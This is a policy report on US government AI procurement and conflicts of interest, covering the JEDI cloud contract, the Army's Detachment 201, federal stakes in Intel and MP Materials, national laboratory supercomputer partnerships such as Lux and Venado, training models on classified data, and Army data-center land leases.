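In July 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It planned to choose a single supplier, expecting better terms and lower management costs. Competitors suspected that officials with ties to Amazon had written the requirements to favor Amazon. Microsoft won in October 2019, and Amazon then sued, claiming that Trump had turned the Pentagon against it.

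Oracle, an unsuccessful bidder, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about six former officials, including former Defense Secretary Jim Mattis. A seventh complaint concerned an acquisition official who owned shares in Microsoft. Investigators conducted more than 80 interviews and examined 31 gigabytes of email. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement*, released in April 2020, confirmed the allegations against two people, one with ties to each finalist.

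Deap Ubhi, a Pentagon product manager who had worked for Amazon, reopened job talks with the company in September 2017 and accepted an offer on October 27. During that time he kept working on early market research for JEDI, and he lied about the talks three times. He left the Pentagon that November, almost two years before the contract was awarded. The inspector general judged his contribution too small to have given Amazon an advantage. Ubhi declined to be interviewed.

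Stacy Cummings, a senior acquisition official, owned between $15,001 and $50,000 of Microsoft stock. She had disclosed the stock, but she still made recommendations in meetings about whether to change the procurement, while Microsoft was one of two companies left in the competition. The inspector general found that she had broken the ethics rules but had not affected the result.

Investigators did not confirm the allegations against Mattis and the other four, but they criticized the judgment of Victor Gavin, a Navy official who attended a JEDI strategy meeting after accepting a job at Amazon. Gavin had already recused himself from Amazon matters. An ethics lawyer had told him he could attend because the meeting concerned general strategy rather than a particular matter, but Gavin hadn't told the lawyer that he had accepted the job.

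After the award, the Pentagon accidentally gave Amazon an unfair advantage. Staff emailed Amazon 13 confidential evaluations of Microsoft's proposal, and 71 Amazon employees received them before officials noticed. Amazon said it had assumed the Pentagon meant to send them. The contracting team was in a hurry and had not checked the attachments, which shows that a company can get unequal access to information without anyone having a financial interest.

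The inspector general also concluded that choosing a single supplier was consistent with the law. The Court of Federal Claims had already ruled otherwise in July 2019, and the Federal Circuit agreed with that court on appeal in *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States* (2020). The Pentagon had relied on an exception for contracts that fix the price of each service when they are awarded, but JEDI let the supplier add new services at new prices later. A contract for AI models would probably have the same problem, since developers release new models every few months.

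Oracle still lost. The judges reasoned that it would not have won even if the Pentagon had chosen several suppliers, because its data centers had not met a minimum security standard. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021), Oracle asked the Supreme Court whether a contract could stand after a violation of the criminal conflict-of-interest law. The Justice Department defended the contracting officer's finding that potential conflicts had not affected the procurement. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2021, according to SCOTUSblog's *Oracle America Inc. v. United States* (2021).

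The Oracle ruling matters for classified AI because few companies are approved to handle secret data, and a company without approval may be unable to show that it lost a contract because of a conflict of interest. IBM had faced a similar obstacle when it challenged the CIA's cloud contract with Amazon. Approved suppliers could bring a stronger case, but they also want to stay on good terms with the government.

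### What investigators could not ask

Trump had often criticized Amazon and its founder, Jeff Bezos, who also owned the Washington Post. According to a book by Mattis's former speechwriter, Guy Snodgrass, Trump called Mattis in the summer of 2018 and told him to "screw Amazon" by keeping it out of the competition. Snodgrass wrote that Mattis refused. Mattis told investigators that he could not confirm the account and did not recall discussing JEDI with Trump.

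The DoD Office of Inspector General interviewed 25 people about White House influence on the JEDI contract. In seven of these interviews, including those with Defense Secretary Mark Esper and his deputy, a Pentagon lawyer told the witness not to discuss communications with the White House about JEDI, invoking a presidential right to keep them private. The inspector general argued that the right did not apply, since his office was part of the executive branch and could protect the information. After repeated requests, the White House agreed only to written answers, which its lawyers would review first, and did not say how many questions it would allow. Investigators declined the offer.

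They could therefore say little about what passed between the White House and senior officials. They had better evidence about the staff who chose Microsoft. None of those staff reported any pressure, and White House officials did not know who most of them were. But a president can influence a purchase without contacting the evaluators. Esper reviewed the whole procurement in 2019 after Trump publicly questioned it, and could have canceled it or changed its terms. He later recused himself because his son worked for IBM, one of the original bidders.

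Amazon's lawsuit might have produced more answers, because the company wanted to question Trump, Mattis and Esper under oath. In April 2021 Judge Patricia Campbell-Smith refused to dismiss Amazon's claim of political interference. The Pentagon canceled JEDI on July 6, before she had ruled on the request to question the three men (Nix and Capaccio, 2021, *Pentagon discards $10 billion cloud deal awarded to Microsoft*). Its acting chief information officer, John Sherman, said the department's needs had changed and denied that endless litigation was the main reason. Needs probably had changed in three and a half years, but Pentagon officials had also said earlier in 2021 that they might abandon the contract if the court let the claim proceed.

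The dispute continued into 2026. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, accuses the inspector general's office of cutting corners in its 2020 investigation and is demanding its records. The office replied in March that the committee lacked jurisdiction. In his June letter responding to the office, Grassley (2026) quotes it as saying that the current inspector general, Platte Moring, had recused himself because of "substantial participation in JEDI-related matters, including litigation". The letter is mostly about Congress's right to the records and adds little evidence about the contract.

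### Executives in uniform

On June 13, 2025, the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. They formed a new unit, Detachment 201, to serve as part-time senior advisers on technology, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). Members serve at least 112 hours a year, or about 14 working days, and may work remotely, as The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* reports.

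The Army has described their work only in general terms. It credits the first four with advice on munitions supply chains, industrial investment, autonomous systems and defenses against drones. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said they had also helped it send software developers to operational units, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026).

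Two weeks after the ceremony, Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the four would not step back from business dealings with the Pentagon. An Army spokesman, Steve Warren, said they would not make purchasing decisions and that favoritism was not in the Army's interest. A year later another spokesman, Orlandon Howard, told DefenseScoop that recusal from any matter affecting members' financial interests was "mandatory". Members must also disclose their finances and take ethics training every year, and they may not take part in choosing suppliers. A lawyer must review each task.

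Both statements could be true if the first was about the executives' civilian jobs. Sankar could then keep selling Palantir's software to the Army as an executive, but he could not advise the Army on buying it while serving as an officer. Section 208 would have required that limit on his advice from the start, regardless of what the Army told reporters in 2025.

Critics have good reason to worry about the money involved. Military.com reported that Sankar sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock in 2024. His Army pay would be roughly $10,000 a year, which he promised to donate to a soldiers' charity. Palantir had a $759 million Army contract for AI, and OpenAI announced a $200 million Pentagon contract within days of the ceremony. The commissions are unlikely to have led to the OpenAI contract, because one of that size usually takes months to arrange, but the timing looked bad. Most of the nearly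 two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides who spoke to Military.com supported bringing technologists into uniform but worried about the lack of oversight.

On July 1, 2025, the Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments. It warned that the executives might use their positions or nonpublic information to help their employers, MeriTalk reported. The Army answers that the unit has "very tight guardrails", in Miller's words. He said that Sankar, for example, may not deal with AI programs as a reservist and has instead advised on managing talent. If the Army enforces that restriction strictly, it gives up much of the expertise it recruited him for. Miller also argues that units take advice more seriously from someone in uniform.

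Recusal works best for contracts, where it is clear which companies will gain, and is less useful for general advice. An officer who persuades the Army to give AI agents to every unit helps all the companies that sell them, perhaps including the officer's own employer, but Section 208 may not apply because the advice concerns broad policy. When Gavin asked about the JEDI meeting, his ethics lawyer made the same distinction. The Army's promise of recusal from "any matter" sounds broader than the statute, but its value depends on how the lawyers who review each task apply it.

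Outsiders can't easily check, because members disclose their finances on a confidential form. Cummings, by contrast, had reported her Microsoft shares on a public one. Public disclosure didn't stop her from attending the meetings, but it gives journalists and rivals a chance to notice a conflict that the ethics lawyers have missed.

The Army added three members on June 10, 2026: Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research lab. An investor is harder to screen than an executive because a venture fund may own stakes in dozens of companies and buy into new ones at any time. The lawyers would need an up-to-date list of the fund's investments each time they reviewed one of Pullara's tasks.

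### When the government has the conflict

The rules on organizational conflicts apply to contractors, and Section 208 applies to individuals. An agency may have conflicting interests of its own without anyone in it breaking either set of rules. Such conflicts are becoming more common as the government takes on more roles in the same companies' business.

In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from $5.7 billion in grants that had been awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the military. The government is therefore both Intel's customer and one of its largest shareholders. It took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's directors in most cases, which limits its power over the company, but its shares still gain value when Intel wins business. If a laboratory had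 to choose between supercomputers with Intel and AMD chips, the government would partly own one bidder's chip supplier.

A month earlier the Pentagon had agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets from them. The purchase was to make the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder. The Pentagon also guaranteed a ten-year minimum price for some of the company's output and buyers for all the magnets from a new plant. There is a fair argument for the deal, because China dominates the market and private investors had been unwilling to bear the risk alone. But the Pentagon now has a financial reason to prefer MP Materials over any later competitor, even one with better magnets.

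The Commerce Department has the most potentially conflicting roles in AI. It negotiated the Intel stake, promotes exports of American AI and licenses foreign sales of advanced chips. It also houses CAISI, which tests models and whose independence depends partly on the department's other interests. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licenses. Commerce is supposed to refuse a license if a sale would endanger national security, but under that arrangement the government would lose its share of the revenue from any sale Commerce blocked.

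The Energy Department has offered public land to data center developers, hosts company machines at its laboratories and helps test models for nuclear risks. If the department takes computing capacity as rent, it has an interest in the data center opening on time. If its experts then found a safety problem in the tenant's model, reporting it could delay the computing that other parts of the department were waiting for.

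Dependence on a supplier can create a similar problem even if the government owns nothing. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to find and choose targets. Public money paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The article also notes that the Pentagon struggled to remove Anthropic's models from important systems after declaring the company a supply chain risk. An agency has little reason to look hard for faults in a supplier it can't replace, although it also has the most to lose if the supplier's system fails.

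Congress could separate the roles, as it did in 1974 when it took the regulation of civilian reactors away from the agency that promoted nuclear power. A smaller step would be to have one department hold the government's shares and another test the products and license the exports. Both departments would still answer to the same president, and the JEDI investigation showed that the White House can keep an inspector general from questioning officials about the White House's role in a contract.

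## Company machines and models inside the national laboratories

At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, the Energy Department is landlord, customer and business partner to the chipmaker AMD. AMD helped pay for a computer there called Lux, the laboratory runs it, and other companies can buy time on it. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the government owns the computer, Venado, which unlike Lux handles classified data, and OpenAI supplied the model that runs on it.

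The department now treats such partnerships as part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. He told the department to build a shared platform for science and AI that connects the laboratories' supercomputers, commercial clouds and the government's scientific data. Researchers are meant to use it to train models on that data and run experiments with AI agents.

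### Lux

The Department of Energy announced Lux and a larger machine, Discovery, on October 27, 2025, and put the public and private investment in the pair at more than $1 billion. An unnamed official told Reuters that the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power (story reprinted in IEEE ComSoc's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD*). Those terms fit Lux but not Discovery, which comes under the "traditional procurement model", according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025). The department did not say how much of the $1 billion was public money or how much went to each machine.

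Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which operates Lux for the department, has published more about how it divides the machine's time. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year. (A node-hour is an hour's use of one node, which in Lux is a computer with eight AMD chips.) Half go to Genesis Mission research, and the laboratory reserves the other half for users who pay the department's rate for proprietary work. AMD will use some of that second half for development and testing, and offer some to public or private partners.

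A partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six months, enough to run about 40 nodes continuously. The paid half totals 875,000 node-hours in six months, which is enough for at most five partners, and fewer after AMD takes its share.

The department sets priorities for the Genesis half of Lux through the projects it funds. In the paid half, priority depends on who buys time, and AMD helps choose the buyers. AMD can therefore use Lux to attract customers as well as for testing, because a partner that has tuned its software for the machine has a reason to buy AMD's chips afterwards.

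What AMD pays is less clear. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood understands that the company will buy its computing time from the laboratory on "some sort of cost recovery basis". If so, AMD is a supplier, investor and customer, and its purchases help pay for running the machine.

Oak Ridge has not disclosed the type of contract under which AMD supplied Lux. A lease, a joint research agreement, or a discounted sale tied to a promise to buy computing time would each fit the public description. The type matters if the partners have a dispute, because the government would own the chips after a sale and could keep using them, but AMD could take them back under a lease. The size of AMD's contribution is not public either.

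Thomas Zacharia, the AMD senior vice president who presents both machines for the company, directed Oak Ridge until the end of 2022. As director he worked for the laboratory's contractor, so the criminal ban on officials' conflicts of interest did not cover him. There is no sign that his former job won AMD the deal, and the company was a strong candidate because its chips already powered Oak Ridge's Frontier. But competitors have little to examine when a partnership's terms are unpublished, whereas a losing bidder for an ordinary contract can protest.

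Classified data is also not allowed on Lux, which has the same security controls as Frontier. Those controls allow export-controlled data, and Oak Ridge plans to add stricter ones for health records and for military technology covered by arms-export rules.

When the partners announced Lux in October 2025, they expected to have it running within six months. In July 2026 it was still under construction, and funded projects were due to start in October, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reported that Lux entered the list in 14th place on November 16. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live. That was nearly 13 months after the announcement, about twice as long as planned.

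### Discovery, an ordinary purchase

In an ordinary supercomputer purchase, the laboratory specifies its needs, invites bids and chooses a builder. It often signs the contract before the chips exist, and it tests the finished machine before accepting it. The government then owns the computer and allocates all of its time. At Oak Ridge, outside scientists apply for most of the time on Frontier, and reviewers choose among their proposals.

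Discovery follows this pattern. HPE, which built Frontier, leads the project, and AMD supplies the chips. Oak Ridge expects delivery in 2028 and operation in 2029. AMD is paid for its chips and has not announced that it will get any of the computing time.

The department credits the new model with cutting the wait for a supercomputer from years to months, but Lux was also easier to deliver than Discovery. Lux has only about 4,000 chips, of a type AMD was already selling, and they went into an existing computing center. Discovery is far more powerful and depends on chips that were still in development when the department ordered it. Co-investment saves time mainly by avoiding the wait for public money. If Congress had already supplied that money and officials had moved quickly, Oak Ridge might have had 4,000 finished chips just as soon by buying them itself.

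It also leaves more room for the terms to change without public notice. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The next evolution in leadership-class artificial intelligence supercomputing systems* described a role for Oracle's cloud in Lux. Lockwood noticed that the references to Oracle quietly disappeared around early 2026.

### Argonne's Nvidia and Oracle machines

Oracle has a bigger role at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. In October 2025 the department, Nvidia and Oracle announced two machines there, Equinox with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice with 100,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* put Solstice's power at 200 megawatts. That is almost six times the peak power of Livermore's El Capitan, but about a fifth of what xAI's Colossus 2 can draw.

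As at Oak Ridge, the partners promised to share the investment and the computing power. Oracle agreed to give the department's researchers time on its existing chips in the meantime. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, scientists will use the two machines to train new frontier models for open science. If they do, the department will have moved from running companies' models to building its own, although on hardware it may only partly control.

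Much less is known about the Solstice deal than about Lux. E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* reported that the department gave neither a cost nor a delivery date for Solstice. Lockwood could not tell who was paying for it or exactly what research it was for. The partners have not published how they will divide the computing hours or who will own the chips. They also have not published whether Oracle may sell its share to commercial customers, a right worth billions of dollars on a machine with 100,000 chips.

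NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026. Around the middle of that year, Argonne National Laboratory still described both machines as "in the planning stages".

| | Lux | Discovery | Equinox and Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Co-investment with AMD | Competitive purchase | Co-investment with Nvidia and Oracle |
| Use of the time | Half for the Genesis Mission, half for paying users, including AMD | Government decides | "Shared", in unknown proportions |
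| Status | Running since November 2026 | Delivery due in 2028 | Still being planned in mid-2026 |
| Main terms not public | Contract type, owner of the chips, AMD's contribution and price | Public cost of this machine alone | Contract type, owner of the chips, cost, division of the time |

### The Genesis Mission a year on

The mission has grown quickly in membership and announced commitments. In May 2026 the department created a consortium for its partners, which by July had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. That month officials named the first 278 projects and announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). The government's list of challenges includes chronic disease, the power grid and faster design of weapons systems. The program also aims to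 have an error-correcting quantum computer by 2028.

The computing has come more slowly. Lux is the first of the mission's new machines to start running, so most projects must rely on older government computers or on clouds. Microsoft offered $60 million in July, with $40 million as credit for its own cloud over three years and the rest for engineering and support. Burt calls the offer a drop in the bucket. It may still be a good investment for Microsoft, since the credits, like Amazon's for the intelligence agencies, make its cloud harder to leave.

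The weapons laboratories continue to get their own machines. According to the NNSA (2026), HPE will build two at Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision, with Nvidia's next generation of chips. The NNSA first announced the two machines in October 2025.

### OpenAI's model on Venado

OpenAI's arrangement with Los Alamos predates the Genesis Mission. In January 2025, the company agreed to put one of its reasoning models on the lab's Venado supercomputer, which HPE had built the year before with 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine a CPU and a GPU. OpenAI and Microsoft were to deploy the model together, and researchers at Livermore and Sandia would share it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). The Albuquerque Journal reported that, according to OpenAI, up to 15,000 scientists would have access.

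Venado spent its first year on unclassified research in fields such as materials science, disease treatment and the electricity grid. Los Alamos moved it to a secure network in 2025, as it had always planned. By that August it was running o3, which OpenAI had released to the public in April (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Users now need a clearance, so the real number of users is probably well below 15,000.

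Most customers send their questions over the internet to the developer's computers. A machine on a closed classified network can't reach those computers, so it needs its own copy of the weights. Somebody has to carry the files in on physical storage, check them for malicious code and load them into software that the laboratory controls. Los Alamos did not describe these steps when it announced the result, or say whether the weights are encrypted and who holds the keys. Encryption and control of the keys would determine whether laboratory staff can examine the weights or only send the model questions.

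OpenAI has given up most of its ability to see how its model is used on Venado. From outside, it cannot look for misuse, change the model overnight or cut off a customer, all of which it can do on its public service. Its engineers may read the questions and answers only if they have the right clearance and a need to know. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it would selectively review uses for nuclear security, and that researchers with clearances would advise on safety. This gives the company some say, but only through a few people who cannot tell most of their colleagues what they have seen.

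The laboratory's scientists can ask the model questions that contain Restricted Data and judge the answers, which nobody at OpenAI without a clearance can do. But they can't learn from the weights what data OpenAI trained the model on, or how it behaved in the company's internal tests.

Officials have described only the types of work involved. Teresa Robbins, then the NNSA's acting head, said the agency was using AI to analyze diagnostic data, plan experiments and improve how it runs its sites. Los Alamos listed plutonium aging and protections against biological threats as subjects for Venado. Unsurprisingly, the lab has not published a result from the classified system that outsiders could check, which makes claims about the model's value there hard to judge.

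Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes a reporter's January visit to the laboratory, where scientists were enthusiastic about AI and relaxed about its dangers. Asked about the chance that AI might cause a global catastrophe, Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said, "We don't talk about it." This makes sense for a physicist who treats the model as a better calculator, but it is less reassuring as a safety policy, because a laboratory can get wrong answers from a model, or lose secrets through it, without a global catastrophe.

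Kevin Weil represented OpenAI at the August 2025 announcement, two months after the Army swore him in as a reserve officer. The Army's promise of recusal covers only his work in uniform, so it did not apply to his appearance for the company.

### Who owns a model tuned on secret data?

Los Alamos has said that Venado runs OpenAI's model, but it has not said that anyone has trained the model further there. Further training, or tuning, would raise a harder question of ownership. If a laboratory tuned a model on decades of weapons reports to teach it their vocabulary and methods, the resulting weights would depend on both the company's original weights and the government's reports.

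Classification determines who controls the tuned model. A model can memorize and repeat passages from its training data, so officials would have to treat the tuned weights as classified at the level of the most sensitive report used. If the reports contained Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act would also apply. The company could not take the tuned model back to its own offices, sell it or show it to engineers who lack clearances.

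Controlling the tuned model would not let the government use it freely, because most of its weights would still come from the company's original. The license would determine whether the laboratory could copy the model to another site, give it to another agency or keep running it after the contract ended. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, so companies rely on trade secrecy and on the contract. OpenAI's contract for Venado is not public.

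The property is easier to divide if engineers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter. If *W* is a table of numbers in the original model, the tuned model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables. A *W* with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter has 320,000 numbers, about 0.3 percent as many. The contract can then give the government the adapter and leave *W* with the company.

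The government would own the adapter outright, but an adapter works only with the model it was made for. When the company releases a better model, the laboratory has to tune again, and if the company withdraws the license, the adapter becomes useless. An open-weight model would solve this problem, but the laboratory would have to start from a weaker model.

Know-how is harder to divide between a laboratory and a company than files are. Suppose a cleared OpenAI engineer helps with the tuning and discovers that a certain order of training works unusually well. The reports are secret, but the technique may not be, and the engineer is unlikely to forget it. The executive order on the Genesis Mission told the Energy Department to set clear policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets. Those policies will matter more to the companies than the rental of a few thousand chips, because what they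 learn at the laboratories could improve the products they sell to other customers.

### Training on the secrets themselves

In a 2025 law, Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million to start working with industry on "transformational artificial intelligence models" trained on the laboratories' scientific data. The work attracts companies because they are running short of good text from the internet. The laboratories hold decades of measurements and can simulate nuclear reactions and failing materials in more detail than anyone else can.

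The three weapons laboratories have also tried training a model together without pooling their data. In federated training, each laboratory trains a copy of the same model on its own files and shares only the changes to the weights, which the partners then combine. Because the files stay at each site, no single break-in exposes them all. But the weight changes can contain traces of the data, and the combined model may contain information from all three sites, so the laboratories must protect that model at least as carefully as the files.

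In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI developers train military versions of their models on classified data. A defense official told the magazine that the training would take place in data centers accredited for secret work, that the Pentagon would still own the data, and that cleared company staff might in rare cases see some of it. The Pentagon intended to try the method on unclassified material first.

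The main difficulty is need-to-know. A filing system can check whether each reader may open each document, but a model trained on all the documents has no such boundaries, so an analyst cleared for one operation might get an answer that draws on another. Officials could train a separate model for each group of users, but this would be costly and would give each model less to learn from. They could also keep the documents outside the model and let it look up only those the user may read. This is safer for most questions about particular facts, and it also lets officials delete a document later. Training makes more sense for skills such as reading radar images, where the model has to learn a pattern and no single document holds the answer.

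### Security where the two worlds meet

In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Jacob Wentz points out that nuclear weapons systems run on closed networks, but that much of the work of preparing data and training models takes place in more open, less protected ones. He worries that a foreign spy who broke into one of these to steal a company's model might also find information useful for understanding nuclear weapons.

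Wentz's most unusual concern is escalation. If American officials saw an intruder near systems connected with nuclear work, they might mistake a commercial theft for preparation for an attack and respond much more strongly. He thinks fear of such escalation could also deter some attackers. The danger is hard to estimate, and Wentz cites no case in which such a theft led to a crisis. The danger would be greatest at a weapons laboratory, where an intruder's purpose is hardest to judge, and small at a science laboratory like Argonne.

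His second concern, more ordinary and more likely to come true, is that the American Science Cloud will be only as secure as its most careless member. The mission is building this cloud to share data among laboratories, universities and companies, so an attacker could get the laboratories' data from a partner without breaching a laboratory. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has already used stolen keys and cloud accounts to take data from other valuable targets. The consortium has more than 340 members, which makes this risk a serious objection to sharing data by default.

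Wentz recommends checking the identity of every member of the cloud and keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories. He also wants Congress to renew the 2015 law that protects companies when they share warnings about cyberattacks. He wants the government to designate leading AI developers as critical infrastructure, which would bring them faster help and better intelligence. These measures all address break-ins by outsiders, and would not help a laboratory that installed a model with a fault or a hidden instruction already in its weights.

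### Should the public own the machines?

Some critics think the government should stop depending on the companies altogether. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue that the government should build and run its own AI computing and models, using its own experts. They say an agency that relies on a few firms exposes itself to those firms' prices and other interests, including business abroad, and gradually loses the ability to judge what it is buying.

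The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, warns that if a public program rents its computing from the largest cloud companies, it gives more money and influence to the firms it was supposed to counterbalance. Lux and Solstice are open to this objection because each gives a supplier a privileged place inside a laboratory, even though it also adds to public computing.

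Lockwood, who has worked on supercomputers at an Energy Department laboratory and at Microsoft, objects that the government cannot match the companies' spending. He adds that a laboratory that commits to a design years before delivery will receive a machine already behind those on the market. The figures support him on training frontier models. Even if each Lux chip is generously counted as three Nvidia H100s, Lux has about 1 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The $5 billion committed to the whole Genesis Mission is less than 1 percent of what the biggest American technology companies are expected to spend on computing clusters this year.

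The figures matter less if the government only wants to run a model that somebody else has trained. Venado was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world in August 2025 and far smaller than a company's cluster, but three weapons laboratories could share a leading model on it. An agency can buy finished chips for that purpose without designing a machine years ahead, and can afford to replace them. The model would still belong to a company, as Sitaraman and Pascal would point out, but the government would at least decide where to put the machine, who could use it and which model to load next.

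Los Alamos could move Venado to a classified network because no outside customer had a claim on it. To do the same with Lux, Oak Ridge would first have to buy out AMD and everyone else who had paid for time.

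## Leasing public land for private AI data centers

In March 2026 the US Army picked two developers to build commercial data centers on its bases, and wants them to pay rent in computing instead of cash. Carlyle, an investment firm, would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, near El Paso, Texas. CyrusOne, a data center operator owned by funds of the investment firms KKR and BlackRock, would build on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the developers would bear every cost from financing to decommissioning. They would lease the land for 50 years and could sell any computing the Army didn't take.

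When a national laboratory hosts a company's machines, the government at least owns the building. Under these leases it would own only the land.

The Army wants about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss by late 2027, and the whole complex would need 3 gigawatts by 2029, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. El Paso Electric, which serves 460,000 customers, has never had to supply much more than 2.3 gigawatts. Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business, and the military would get a more secure portion. In Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*, an Army spokesperson called the military's share "a key portion" of the site's computing but gave no figure.

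It's also unclear what form the computing would take. Data center developers often rent out halls with power and cooling, and their tenants bring the chips. If Carlyle paid its rent with such a hall, the Army would have to buy the chips. If it paid with ready-to-use computing, Carlyle would have to buy the chips or get them from a tenant. Chips usually cost more than the building around them, so the difference between the two forms of rent could be worth more than the land.

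### Signed or not?

In its March announcement, the Army said the deal was "not yet final" and gave each company a period of exclusive negotiations. In late April, officials still had no definitive agreement with Carlyle. At the end of August, KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal* still described the Dugway project as a proposal.

Carlyle may have signed a preliminary document for the land at Fort Bliss, not a final lease. In December, In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* reported that Carlyle had leased the land, citing a Military.com reporter, but that is weak evidence for a 50-year commitment. The Army had told Truthout that it must complete a detailed environmental review before signing any final lease. In May, Representative Veronica Escobar (2026), a Democrat from El Paso, wrote that officials planned to sign a term sheet, begin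 the review almost immediately and finish it by the end of the year.

### What the lease law allows

The Army is relying on section 2667 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Leases*), which lets a military department rent out land it doesn't currently need but wants to keep. Most such leases are small. In fiscal year 2010, the services had about 3,000 ordinary leases for farming, grazing and cell towers, which brought in $20.8 million. The services call the longer, more complicated kind "enhanced use leases," a term the statute doesn't use.

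The secretary of the service sets the terms, but a lease can run for more than five years only if the secretary finds that a longer one would promote the national defense or be in the public interest. The secretary must normally choose the tenant by competition if the lease lasts more than a year or is worth more than $100,000. State and local governments may tax the tenant's interest, so Carlyle could owe local property tax on its buildings even though the land is exempt.

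The rent must be at least the fair market value of the lease, "as determined by the Secretary", whose department is the landlord. The tenant may pay in cash or in kind. The statute's examples of in-kind payment include construction, maintenance, electricity, the use of facilities, and other services related to activities on the leased land. Computing isn't listed, but it easily fits the last item when the data center is on that land.

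In-kind rent also gives the Army more freedom from Congress. Cash rent goes into a special Treasury account, and the Army can spend it only as Congress provides in an appropriation act. At least half must be available to the base that earned it. Computing provided as rent would go directly to the Army without an appropriation. If the developer built the Army a new facility as rent, the facility would be exempt from the rules on reporting property deals to Congress and authorizing military construction. The Armed Services committees would still receive a report on the lease, because another section of the U.S. Code requires one for leases with a rental value above $750,000 a year.

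The statute is much stricter about the Army's own payments. A lease may not commit the Pentagon to pay the tenant more than $500,000 a year. The Army therefore can't promise in the lease to become a large paying customer, and it must buy any computing beyond what the rent covers under a separate contract. The U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), the January notice inviting bids, required developers' projects to be viable without any Army commitment.

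The secretary must also keep the right to revoke a lease at any time, unless leaving it out would promote the national defense or be in the public interest. GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2011) found that seven of the nine enhanced use leases it examined had no such right. Officials said banks won't lend for a building if the government can evict its owner before the loan is repaid. None of the seven files analyzed why giving up the right served the public. Each of the Army's two projects should involve billions of dollars of private investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026), so the lenders will probably insist on the same concession.

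### How the earlier leases turned out

Several of the leases GAO studied earned far less than the services had forecast. At Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, a developer was supposed to build offices and laboratories and share the rent with the Army. The lease guaranteed no minimum, and by the end of 2010 the Army had received $1.7 million, 77 percent less than it expected. The Air Force estimated that a project at Hill Air Force Base in Utah would pay for about $385 million of improvements over its life, but construction of the commercial buildings had not begun two years after the lease was signed. At Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, the tenant paid nothing for five years, and the Air Force ended the lease.

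The services blamed the recession, which is a reasonable explanation for office buildings. Demand for AI computing is much stronger now than demand for offices was in 2010, but a 50-year lease will last through several booms and downturns, and rent that depends on the developer's success will fall during the downturns.

Fort Sam Houston in Texas is a more worrying precedent. The Army leased three old buildings to a developer who was to renovate them and rent them to private companies. Few companies came, so the Army rented most of the renovated space itself. Officials told GAO that nearly all the income they still expected from the deal was a share of the rent the Army was paying the developer. The Fort Bliss data center was promoted as costing taxpayers nothing, but the Army could similarly end up supporting it if commercial tenants stayed away.

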